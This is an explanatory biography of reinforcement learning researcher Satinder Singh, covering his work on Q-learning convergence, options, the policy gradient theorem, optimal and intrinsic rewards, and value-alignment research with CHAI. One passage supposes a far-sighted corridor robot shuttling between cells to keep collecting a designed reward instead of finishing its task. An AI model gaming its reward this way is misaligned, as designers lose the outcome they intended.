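# Satinder Singh: career and work in reinforcement learning

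## How did Satinder Singh get from Andrew Barto's group at UMass to AT&T Labs?

Satinder Singh is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He completed a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1993 and then held posts at MIT, the University of Colorado Boulder and AT&T Labs. He later became a professor at the University of Michigan and directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 2006 to 2017, according to a speaker biography from the Goergen Institute for Data Science (2017). When Robin Chauhan interviewed him for the podcast TalkRL in June 2025, Singh was at both Google DeepMind and Michigan. Most of his papers list him as Satinder Singh, and several from the early 1990s as Satinder P. Singh. The University of Michigan's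 *Satinder Singh Baveja* page uses that longer name, while its *Faculty Promotions 2008* (2008) lists him as Satinder Baveja.

### Basic ideas of reinforcement learning

A robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger in cell 4. The robot is the agent. It observes its cell, moves left or right, and learns from what happens. On one move in five, its wheels slip and it stays where it is. Every move brings a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the charger, so it collects the most reward by arriving quickly. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, such as "always go right". The cells, the actions, the chances of moving or slipping, and the rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the future depends only on the present state and action.

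A value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state under a given policy. Under "always go right" the robot needs 1.25 moves on average to advance one cell, so cells 3, 2 and 1 have values of −1.25, −2.5 and −3.75. Actions have values too. Going right from cell 2 is worth −2.5, whereas going left once and then returning to the policy is worth −4.5. Dynamic programming, an older family of methods, can calculate these values when all the probabilities are known, by sweeping over the states repeatedly until the values converge. An RL agent usually lacks the probabilities and has to estimate values from its own moves.

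Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with a single update. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it revises its estimate Q of that action's value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Much of Singh's early work examined when this kind of update is reliable and how to make it faster.

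### Doctorate under Andrew Barto

Singh's first degree was a bachelor's in electrical and electronics engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, according to *Satinder Baveja*, a profile on me.sh. The profile gives no year for the degree, and the institutional biographies don't mention it, so it remains unconfirmed.

Singh's doctorate is better documented. The Autonomous Learning Laboratory, which Andrew Barto founded at UMass, lists Singh among its doctoral alumni, with Barto as his adviser and 1993 as the year. Its *ALL Publications, 1978-1993* dates his thesis, *Learning to Solve Markovian Decision Processes*, to November 1993. Barto and an earlier student, Richard Sutton, received the 2024 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, according to Manning CICS's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025). In an interview that UMass Amherst quotes, Barto said reinforcement learning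 was "extremely unfashionable" when they took it up.

Singh began publishing with Barto in 1990. Some of their papers compare RL with dynamic programming, and others, written with James Houk, model how the cerebellum might learn to control a limb. Barto and Singh resumed their joint work in 2004 with papers on intrinsic reward, which appear in UMass Amherst's *A. G. Barto's Publications*.

In his thesis, Singh connected RL to stochastic approximation, the mathematics of solving equations from noisy measurements. In the corridor, for example, the value of going right from cell 2 is an average over slips and successes, but the robot observes only one outcome at a time. Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each outcome, and the noise cancels over many repetitions, as in other stochastic approximation procedures. This connection let Singh treat the RL algorithms proposed up to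 then within one framework and distinguish them from dynamic programming, which uses the known probabilities to average over all the outcomes at once.

Other results in the thesis dealt with approximation. A realistic problem has too many states for an agent to store an exact value for each, so it has to use estimates. In 1994, Singh and Richard Yee, who also worked in the laboratory, published a bound on how much errors in these estimates can hurt performance. If no state's estimated value is off by more than ε, an agent that always takes the action that looks best under those estimates loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With ε = 1, the loss is at most 18 when γ = 0.9 but can reach 198 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weaker for agents that give more weight to distant rewards.

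The rest of the thesis was about scaling up RL. Learning was slow, and an agent that had mastered one task had to start the next from scratch. Singh built three systems, CQ-L, H-DYNA and BB-RL, that use solutions to simple tasks to speed up learning on harder ones.

Compositional Q-learning (CQ-L) reuses value functions. In *The Efficient Learning of Multiple Task Sequences*, Singh considered tasks that string simpler ones together, such as going to A and then to B, where the agent isn't told where one part ends and the next begins. Separate modules learn the simple tasks, and a gating component learns which module to use at each moment. Reuse takes little extra learning because, while the agent is heading for A, the reward waiting beyond A is the same whichever route it takes, so the value function for that leg is the one for "go to A" plus a constant. Tham and Prager later used the method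 to control a simulated robot arm with several joints, according to the section *Compositional Q-learning* in Leslie Pack Kaelbling's survey.

In H-DYNA, the agent uses what it learned on simple tasks to build a model of its surroundings. Sutton's earlier DYNA system let an agent practise on experience simulated one time step at a time. Singh (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Abstract Models*, added coarser models that omit the detail of individual steps. An abstract action in such a model represents the intention to reach a particular state, however many steps that takes. Singh (1992), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms by Learning Variable Temporal Resolution Models*, proved that under certain conditions an agent can solve a new task by simulating only these abstract actions.

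In BB-RL, the agent treats each policy it has learned for a simple task as a single action in the harder one. Singh, Barto and two roboticists at UMass applied much the same idea to keeping a robot from crashing while it learns.

### Limiting exploration to safe policies

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes perform unacceptably, and with expensive hardware even one bad trial may be too many. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto, Roderic Grupen and Christopher Connolly noted that earlier RL research had not addressed how to guarantee a minimum level of performance during learning. Singh did the work while finishing the doctorate and presented it at the 1993 Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference.

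Their approach was to choose the agent's actions so that most bad policies were out of reach. They started from a path-planning method of Connolly's, which assigns a height to every point on a map by solving Laplace's equation, with the obstacles and the goal as boundary conditions. The resulting surface has no hollows in its interior, so a robot that keeps heading downhill cannot get stuck on the way to the goal. Two types of boundary condition produce two kinds of path. On a Dirichlet path the robot moves away from obstacles at right angles, and on a Neumann path it skirts along them. The agent's only decision in each state s was how to mix the Dirichlet direction D with the Neumann direction N:

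action = [1 − k(s)] D(s) + k(s) N(s), with k(s) between 0 and 1

At a wall, D points straight away from it and N runs parallel to it, so no mixture of the two drives the robot into the wall. The robot could stall only where the two directions cancel exactly, and the program can check for that. The guarantee against collisions assumes that the robot can change its motion instantly. The simulated robot's acceleration was limited, so the method reduced the risk of a crash but did not eliminate it.

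The researchers used Q-learning to find the mixture of the two path types that reached the goal fastest, in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a corridor and in a horseshoe-shaped corridor. In both, the learned mixture beat either path type alone, by a wider margin in the two rooms. They also trained a robot in the two rooms with raw accelerations as its actions. It needed more than 20,000 trials to match what the mixing robot achieved in 100, and it hit the walls more than 200 times, but it eventually found a solution 6% better. Singh and colleagues thought the mixing robot's slightly worse solution would be acceptable in many problems. They gave no crash count for the mixing robot, and its safety depends on someone mapping the obstacles beforehand.

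### Convergence proofs at MIT

By the time of that paper, Singh was a postdoctoral fellow in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. No biography gives the dates, but his MIT address appears in both the 1994 and 1995 volumes of the NIPS proceedings, so he was there from about the end of 1993 into 1994. His main collaborators were Michael Jordan, a former postdoc of Barto's, and Tommi Jaakkola, then a doctoral student.

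The three turned the link with stochastic approximation into a general theorem. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, which the journal *Neural Computation* published in 1994, covered both Q-learning and TD(λ), Sutton's method for predicting future reward. In simplified form, they followed the error Δ in an estimate as the agent learns:

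Δ ← (1 − α) Δ + α F

F is the error in the target towards which the latest experience pulls the estimate. The estimates converge to the right values with probability one under a few conditions. On average F must be smaller than the largest current error by a fixed factor, which discounting provides in Q-learning. The noise in F must have limited variance. And the step sizes that the agent uses for each state and action must satisfy

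α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the estimate can travel any distance from a bad starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually dies away. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimate keeps fluctuating. Step sizes of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on fail the first because they add up to only about 1.64, so learning can stall short of the answer. The first condition also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, which no real agent does.

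Those proofs assumed a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, extended them to agents that group states together. Each state s belongs to a cluster x with probability P(x|s), the agent learns values only for the clusters, and it works out a state's action values as a weighted average:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ P(x|s) Q(x, a)

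Grouping states into clusters breaks the Markov property, since the cluster alone doesn't determine what is likely to happen next. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning still converges if the clusters stay fixed and the agent follows an unchanging policy that keeps trying every action. The values it converges to are exact for a simplified MDP built from the clusters but generally inexact for the original one. They also depend on the policy the agent followed while learning, because that policy determines how often each state contributes to its cluster. Singh and colleagues also tried adjusting the clusters during learning, on random chains of 20 states. The error fell as the clusters adapted and ended lower with more clusters. They called these results preliminary.

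### Colorado and the options framework

Singh next became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder. The speaker biography for Singh's Microsoft Research talk, *On Intrinsic Rewards and Continual Learning*, gives this order of posts but no years. It does not mention a job at the software company Harlequin, which would fall between MIT and Colorado and remains unconfirmed. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement Learning Publications* lists Singh's publications from these years, including a 1996 paper with Sutton on assigning credit to past states and a 1997 paper with Dimitri Bertsekas on using RL to allocate channels in mobile phone networks.

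In March 1998, a first version of *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1998), the paper that introduced options, still listed Singh's Colorado address. Doina Precup, like Sutton and Singh, took a doctorate under Barto. The paper addressed the same problem as H-DYNA, planning at several time scales together. *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs* (McGovern, Precup and colleagues, 1998) gave the example of a traveller who must decide which cities to visit and also whether to fly, drive or walk.

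An option is a course of action with three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows, and the chance of stopping in each state. In the corridor, "go right until you reach the charger" is an option that can start in any cell. A single move is also an option that stops after one step, so an agent can compare long and short courses of action using the same kind of value function. Because options last for different lengths of time, choosing among them forms a semi-Markov decision process, which explains the title. The agent can also look inside an option, learn about it from fragments of experience, and abandon it midway if something better turns up. In the published version, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) stressed that options do not require a particular hierarchy or way of approximating values. They did not solve the problem of how to find good options.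 The three were co-authors again, with David Silver, on *Reward is Enough* (2021), according to the University of Michigan's *Papers in Reverse Chronological Order*.

### AT&T Labs

Singh was a principal research scientist at AT&T Labs, and the affiliation list on the bibliography page *Satinder Singh* gives the location as Florham Park, New Jersey. Neither source gives dates for the job, but the Colorado address of March 1998 suggests that he moved no earlier than that spring.

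Singh often wrote with Michael Kearns. Their *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a 1998 conference paper and a 2002 journal article, addressed a weakness of the MIT theorems, which guarantee the right answer only after unlimited time. In their algorithm, the agent counts its visits, and a state becomes "known" once the agent has tried each action there often enough to estimate the outcomes. The agent then plans using a model of the known states. Either it can already do nearly as well as possible without leaving them, or it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon. Since the number of states is finite, exploration must end. Kearns and Singh proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the planning horizon and the accuracy required. That is still far too long for problems with an astronomical number of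 states.

The AT&T-era result with the most direct bearing on current AI is the policy gradient theorem, from a paper by Sutton, David McAllester, Singh and Yishay Mansour in the NIPS proceedings published in 2000. It concerns agents that adjust a policy directly instead of reading one off a table of values. Such a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s and depends on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The aim is to change θ so that the expected total reward J rises, and for that the agent needs the gradient of J. The difficulty is that a change of policy also changes which states the agent visits, in a way that depends on probabilities it does not know. According to the theorem,

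∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s under its present policy, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the action's value under that policy. The gradient of d does not appear. To see why, write the value of a state as the sum of π(a|s) Q(s, a) over the actions and differentiate. One part of the result contains ∇π. The other contains ∇Q, and since the rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, it reduces to the gradient of the next state's value. Repeating the step at each later state leaves a sum of ∇π terms, weighted by how often the agent gets there.

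The theorem can be checked with a robot that starts in cell 1 of the corridor and always goes right, except in cell 2, where it goes right with probability p. When p is 1, the robot spends an average of 1.25 moves in cell 2, and going right there is worth 2 more than going left, so the theorem gives a gradient of 2.5. Solving the corridor directly gives cell 2 a value of −2.5/p, whose slope at p = 1 is also 2.5.

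An agent can estimate the gradient by acting, because it meets states with the right frequency. Ronald Williams had used this kind of sampled gradient in his 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour showed that a learned approximation can replace the true Q without distorting the gradient, provided its form matches the policy. They also showed that an algorithm built this way converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

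Companies now train language models with descendants of this method, such as PPO and GRPO. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next word or word fragment is the action. The reward may come from a human preference or from checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers can't differentiate this reward with respect to the model's weights, but the theorem makes that unnecessary. They sample answers and raise the probability of the choices that scored better than expected. The convergence proof does not fully apply, because the value estimates in these systems rarely have the form it requires.

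Singh also tested RL in systems that people used. With Diane Litman, Kearns and Marilyn Walker, he built NJFun, a telephone system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. They modeled the conversation as an MDP. The state recorded what the system had understood so far, and the actions included asking an open or a narrow question and confirming an answer or moving on. They collected calls in which the system varied these choices, computed the best policy from those calls and tested it on new callers. They reported a measurable improvement in performance in a 2002 journal article. With Charles Isbell, Kearns and others, Singh worked on Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO that learned from rewards and punishments given by other users. Their paper on Cobot won a best paper award at the 2001 Autonomous Agents conference.

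After AT&T, Singh became chief scientist of Syntek Capital, a venture capital company. The Microsoft biography and the affiliation list both seem to be in reverse chronological order, which would put Syntek between AT&T and Michigan, but neither gives a year for it.

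## What did Singh do as a professor and AI Lab director at Michigan?

After Syntek, Singh moved to Ann Arbor, a move usually dated to 2002. The University of Michigan lists him as a professor of computer science and engineering but gives no start date, so the year is unconfirmed. It is consistent with his publications, which include papers with the Michigan doctoral students Michael James and Matthew Rudary by 2004.

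Singh ran the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 2006 to 2017. Biographies call him its director, and none supports the title "founding director". Rada Mihalcea, who works on natural language processing, was director by 2019 and still held the post in 2026, according to e-HAIL's *Rada Mihalcea elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2026).

The University of Michigan Board of Regents (2018) appointed Singh Toyota Professor of Artificial Intelligence from October 1, 2018 to September 30, 2023. He was the first holder of the chair, the university's first named professorship in AI. Toyota Motor Corporation gave $3 million, of which $2.5 million endowed the chair and the rest supported junior faculty, according to Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota Funds Professorship in AI at U‑Michigan*. Jason Corso, a computer vision researcher, took over the chair on October 1, 2025, according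 to the Board of Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2025). It is unclear who held it in the two years between Singh's appointment and Corso's.

### Predictive state representations

Much of Singh's early work at Michigan concerned agents that cannot observe everything they need to know. If the robot in the corridor of four cells can sense only whether it has reached the charger, cells 1 and 3 look the same to it. Such an agent usually keeps a probability for each hidden state, but someone has to define those states first. In 2002, Michael Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed describing the agent's situation entirely through predictions about what it will observe.

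For the robot, these predictions could be the chances of sensing the charger after one, two and three moves to the right. In cell 1 they are 0, 0 and 0.512, and in cell 3 they are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, so they distinguish cells that look the same to the sensor. In a predictive state representation, a small set of such predictions is enough to calculate the probability of any other sequence of observations. Singh and his students later developed ways to learn these representations from data and plan with them, and extended them to continuous observations, as the University of Michigan's list of his RL papers shows.

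### Separating the designer's measure from the agent's reward

In this work, as in most RL research, Singh took the reward as given. The theory does not depend on where the reward comes from. In papers from 2004 and 2005, Singh, Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez had added an intrinsic reward to help an agent acquire skills. But they assumed a separate reward for the task and did not explain where the intrinsic reward came from.

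Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked to evolution for an answer. Richard Lewis is a psychologist at Michigan. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but its brain produces reward for things like eating and exploring, which only tend to lead to offspring. The three researchers therefore kept two quantities apart. One is a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life. The other is the reward function r, from which the agent learns. For an artificial agent, F is the designer's measure of success. The optimal reward function is

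r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all the reward functions r available to the agent

where h is the history that results when the agent spends its life learning from r in an environment drawn at random from a given set. The agent never tries to maximise F directly. It accumulates r, and F determines which r was the best one to give it.

The corridor shows that the two can differ because the best reward depends on the agent as well as the task. Suppose the robot can look only one move ahead, and its designer wants it to reach the charger in as few moves as possible. With a reward of −1 for every move, left and right look equally good, so the robot wanders. With a reward equal to the number of the cell it lands in, the same robot always goes right. But a robot that plans far ahead would respond to this second reward by shuttling between cells 2 and 3 to keep collecting reward, because reaching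 the charger ends the run.

An optimal reward can never do worse than a copy of F, because the copy is one of the candidates. The experiments were meant to show how much better it could do and what it would look like.

### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh, Lewis and Barto placed an agent in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner held food and another held water. These locations varied between environments but stayed fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

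The agents learned by Q-learning. Their reward depended only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty, with each of the four combinations assigned a value between −1 and 1. The researchers tried 3,240 such reward functions and averaged the fitness that each produced over many sampled environments. For each one they also tried several learning and exploration rates and kept the best result, so that a poor setting would not make a good reward look bad. The best reward function was:

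| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowered its reward by 0.04, although thirst did not count towards fitness. Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. Fitness peaked when this penalty was 0.04, and agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

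In principle, an agent rewarded only for eating could learn the value of water. Q-learning would gradually pass value back from eating to the drinking that made it possible, but this takes time, and the agent's life is limited. The better reward builds in from birth the fact that thirst is bad, which holds in every environment, so the agent only has to learn what varies, such as the way from the water to the food.

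The worst-performing baseline gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues suggested that this reward didn't encourage exploration. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so a small penalty for hunger soon makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, while a reward of zero does not. Part of the gain from a well-chosen reward can therefore come from quirks of the learning algorithm.

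### Play, curiosity and the source of intrinsic reward

In a second experiment, the same grid contained two boxes of food. After opening a box, an agent had to eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

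The best of about 54,000 reward functions for this version penalized hunger less when a box was half open, at −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes. When food appeared, they collected it at a nearly constant rate from the start, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening. The first group also ran between the two boxes, while the others mostly waited beside one.

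An observer might call this behaviour play, and psychologists have long debated what drives it. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward, which was hard to explain if all motivation came from needs such as hunger. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues cited evidence against the idea that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food in the past: children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link, and exploration stays rewarding without further pairing with food.

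They concluded that evolution had built in the reward for exploring just as it had the reward for eating. On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. Even sex only predicts that success, though more closely than childhood play does. The experiments support the view that one process can produce both kinds of reward. They are weaker evidence about how animals evolved, since the researchers chose the features each reward could use and then searched the combinations by computer.

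### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

Jonathan Sorg, a doctoral student of Singh and Lewis, helped apply the idea to engineering. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that designers should often give agents a reward that differs from their own goal, because practical agents have limits. The right reward depends on those limits.

One test used a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. The bird learned a model of its surroundings from what it currently observed, with no memory of where it had already looked. The 2010 paper on evolution reports the results for lifetimes of 10,000 steps. With a reward only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms. Its model wrongly predicted food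 where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. Random movement yielded 60.5 worms. The best reward yielded 408.7, by adding a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently:

bonus = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The bonus led it to search the corridors systematically. It did not repair the model, which went on predicting worms in the wrong places. In a longer test of 200,000 steps, the bird with the bonus ate about two-thirds as many worms per step as an agent that kept track of where it had looked.

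Sorg, Singh and Lewis also let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. If the worm was beyond that range, every action looked equally good, and the bird moved at random. A bird that could not plan at all gained nothing from a better reward, because it ignored rewards. At intermediate planning depths, the recency bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and the bonus no longer helped.

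An unlimited agent already finds the behaviour that scores highest on the designer's measure, so a different reward could only match that score or lower it. Sorg and colleagues stated the general claim as a conjecture and demonstrated it only in this small task. An unlimited agent would also need to know which environments it was likely to face. The agents in the hungry-thirsty experiment did not start with that knowledge, and the reward supplied some of it.

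The researchers chose a separate reward for each planning depth and did not test what happens when an agent outgrows a reward that once helped it, as the far-sighted robot in the corridor does. They also tested whether a reward carries over to a different environment. In the Dark Room, the agent could not tell two neighbouring cells apart. With a reward only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. In the Windy environment, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and its model could not represent the link between the wind and the worm's position. The improved rewards penalised the agent for going where its model made large errors, and gave it a bonus for rarely tried actions so that it would build a model in the first place.

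| Reward given to the agent | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded values | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Estimated optimum | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked well in the other environment, and so did a version with rounded coefficients, so the gains did not depend on exact tuning. But the two environments were similar, and the agent could do well in both by taking the long way round. Sorg and colleagues called this evidence preliminary. They also tried Acrobot, a task they had not designed, in which an agent swings up a two-part arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip sped up learning at every resolution of the value function except the coarsest.

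Other researchers had already altered rewards to speed up learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method of "reward shaping" that leaves the best policy unchanged. This protects the designer's goal, but Singh and colleagues argued that it is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach the best policy. The effect of shaping also fades as the agent learns, but the bird has to keep exploring all its life.

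Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Singh and Lewis applied similar reasoning to how far ahead an agent should plan. If an agent has learned its model from little data, a long plan compounds the model's errors, so planning over a shorter horizon than the one the designer cares about can give better results. Their paper, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, won the best paper award at the 2015 Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems conference (AAMAS), according to the University of Michigan's list of Singh's papers.

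### Learning rewards, and Atari games

The experiments of 2009 and 2010 simulated whole lifetimes for thousands of candidate rewards, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh replaced this search with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is acting. The reward's parameters influence the agent's behaviour through its planning, so they can play the same role as the parameters θ in the policy gradient theorem. The method moves them in the direction that increases the designer's measure. Singh and Lewis co-chaired the committee for Sorg's dissertation on the subject, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

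*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) later extended the approach to agents that learn a policy directly, but still described computing the optimal reward as a big challenge. The framework also assumes that the designer can score the agent's behaviour correctly, so it does not help when the measure is wrong.

By then Singh was also working on deep learning with Honglak Lee, a colleague in the AI Lab. Atari video games had become a common test for RL after DeepMind trained a neural network in 2013 to play several of them from the screen image. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo, Singh, Lee, Lewis and Xiaoshi Wang trained a deep network to play in real time by imitating a planner that was too slow to do so. The planner simulated many possible continuations before each move, so they ran it in advance and trained the network to choose the same moves from the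 screen alone.

In 2015 Junhyuk Oh, Guo, Lee, Lewis and Singh trained a network to predict the next frames of a game from recent frames and the player's action. In a 2016 paper, Guo, Singh, Lewis and Lee combined the Atari work with the research on rewards. A deep network learned a bonus reward that helped their planner choose better moves with a limited number of simulations.

### Collaborators, students and honours

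Lewis was Singh's most frequent partner in work on rewards. With Andrew Howes, they also explained human behaviour as the best that a mind with particular constraints can achieve. With Edmund Durfee, Singh studied how agents make commitments to one another and when agents should ask their users questions. This work led to papers on AI safety. With Michael Wellman, he worked on game theory and on predicting behaviour in networks. A 2012 game theory paper by Singh and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik had an error in its main theorem. Singh includes a corrected version in his publication list, where he thanks Vincent Conitzer for finding the counterexample.

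Singh also worked with medical researchers on projects such as sending text messages to help patients keep taking blood pressure medication and monitoring the moods of people with bipolar disorder through their speech.

Several of his doctoral students became professors. David Wingate and Erik Talvitie, who both worked on predictive representations, went to Brigham Young University and Harvey Mudd College, respectively. Jiang joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Janarthanan Rajendran, who completed a doctorate with Singh in 2021, became an assistant professor at Dalhousie University in January 2024. Oh, who worked with both Lee and Singh, went to DeepMind.

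Besides the AAMAS prize, the University of Michigan's list of Singh's papers records an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2021 Neural Information Processing Systems conference for *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which he wrote with David Abel, Littman, Precup and others.

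## What has Singh done and said about AI's prospects and safety?

Singh's research on optimal rewards assumed that a designer can score an agent's behaviour correctly. In practice, people leave many of their wishes unstated. Someone who sends a robot to fetch coffee doesn't think to add that it should keep mud off the carpet and the cat indoors. From 2016, Singh and several co-authors studied how an agent can learn about such wishes by watching people or asking them. In the 1993 paper on keeping a robot from crashing while it learns, by contrast, the researchers knew in advance what counted as harm.

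### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Some of this work was funded through the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The centre launched in August 2016 with a five-year, $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Open Philanthropy listed Singh among the "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators", along with Michael Wellman of Michigan and five researchers from Berkeley and Cornell, but did not separate the two roles.

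CHAI (2022) says it aims to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that people can still control even if the systems come to make better decisions than humans. When CHAI launched, Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that it would focus on value alignment, which meant training AI systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming.

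Singh was already working on related problems. In 2011 he and Edmund Durfee published on when an agent should ask its user for help, and in January 2016 he and Kareem Amin circulated a first paper on inferring people's rewards. The grant to CHAI later helped pay for two papers on side effects.

CHAI still had a Michigan branch in 2022. In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* page listed Singh as faculty, but also as director of Michigan's AI Lab, a post he left in 2017. The entry is out of date, so it is unconfirmed whether he still takes part.

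### Learning from surprises

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. Suppose a robot watches a person walk around a rug, which takes two seconds longer than crossing it. Keeping the rug clean must be worth at least two seconds to that person, but it could be worth three seconds or an hour. If the detour around a rug in another room adds a minute, the robot can't determine whether the person would want it to take the detour, no matter how many times it has watched the first walk.

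Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considered an agent that acts for the same person in many tasks. They split the reward in each task into two parts:

Y = θ + R

The agent knows R, the reward for the task itself, but has to infer θ, which represents what the person cares about in every task. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers courtesy to other drivers. A car that optimized only R might park neatly but block in the cars beside it.

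Infinitely many versions of θ fit the behaviour seen in any single task. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes no decision. Amin and colleagues proved that if two versions of θ differ in any other way, they lead to different choices in some task.

An agent that can choose which tasks the person demonstrates can find θ quickly. In the tasks that Amin and colleagues designed, the person starts in some state and either stays there or leaves for a neutral state worth 0. If the person stays when R is 0, θ for that state is at least 0. The agent next sets R to −0.5, and if the person now leaves, θ is at most 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, and one task can test all the states together. If θ is known to be between −1 and 1 for every state, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01 for any number of states.

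Usually the agent has to take tasks as they come. In this version it proposes a policy for each task, and the person objects if the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε. The person then demonstrates what to do. Amin and colleagues called this a surprise, and their algorithm limits how many can occur:

1. The agent keeps a region, shaped like an ellipsoid, that contains every θ it still considers possible. It acts as if the θ at the centre were correct.
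2. After a surprise, it knows that the demonstrated policy is better than its own. This rules out the half of the region in which its own policy would have been at least as good.
3. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from the new centre.

Each surprise shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion. But the region always keeps a small area around the true θ, so the shrinking has to end. The total number of surprises is at most

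2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

where d is one less than the number of states. This holds for any number of tasks, even if an adversary chooses them. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 101 surprises in a world of four states but about 14 million in a world of 1,000. A better algorithm could lower these numbers only so far, because Amin and colleagues also proved that in the worst case the number of surprises must grow at least in proportion to d. The outlook is better if θ depends on a few features, such as dirt and noise, since d is then the number of features.

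The agent may never learn θ in full. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent can copy the first demonstration and cause no more surprises, but it learns nothing new. An unfamiliar task can still lead it to make a mistake much later.

Amin and colleagues also covered the more realistic case in which the person watches the agent act and demonstrates one run at a time. The person starts each demonstration from the state where the agent went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach that state. One run gives only noisy evidence of the best policy, so the agent waits for a batch of mistakes before it updates its region. The person objects only after the agent has acted, and the bound limits the number of mistakes regardless of how much damage they do.

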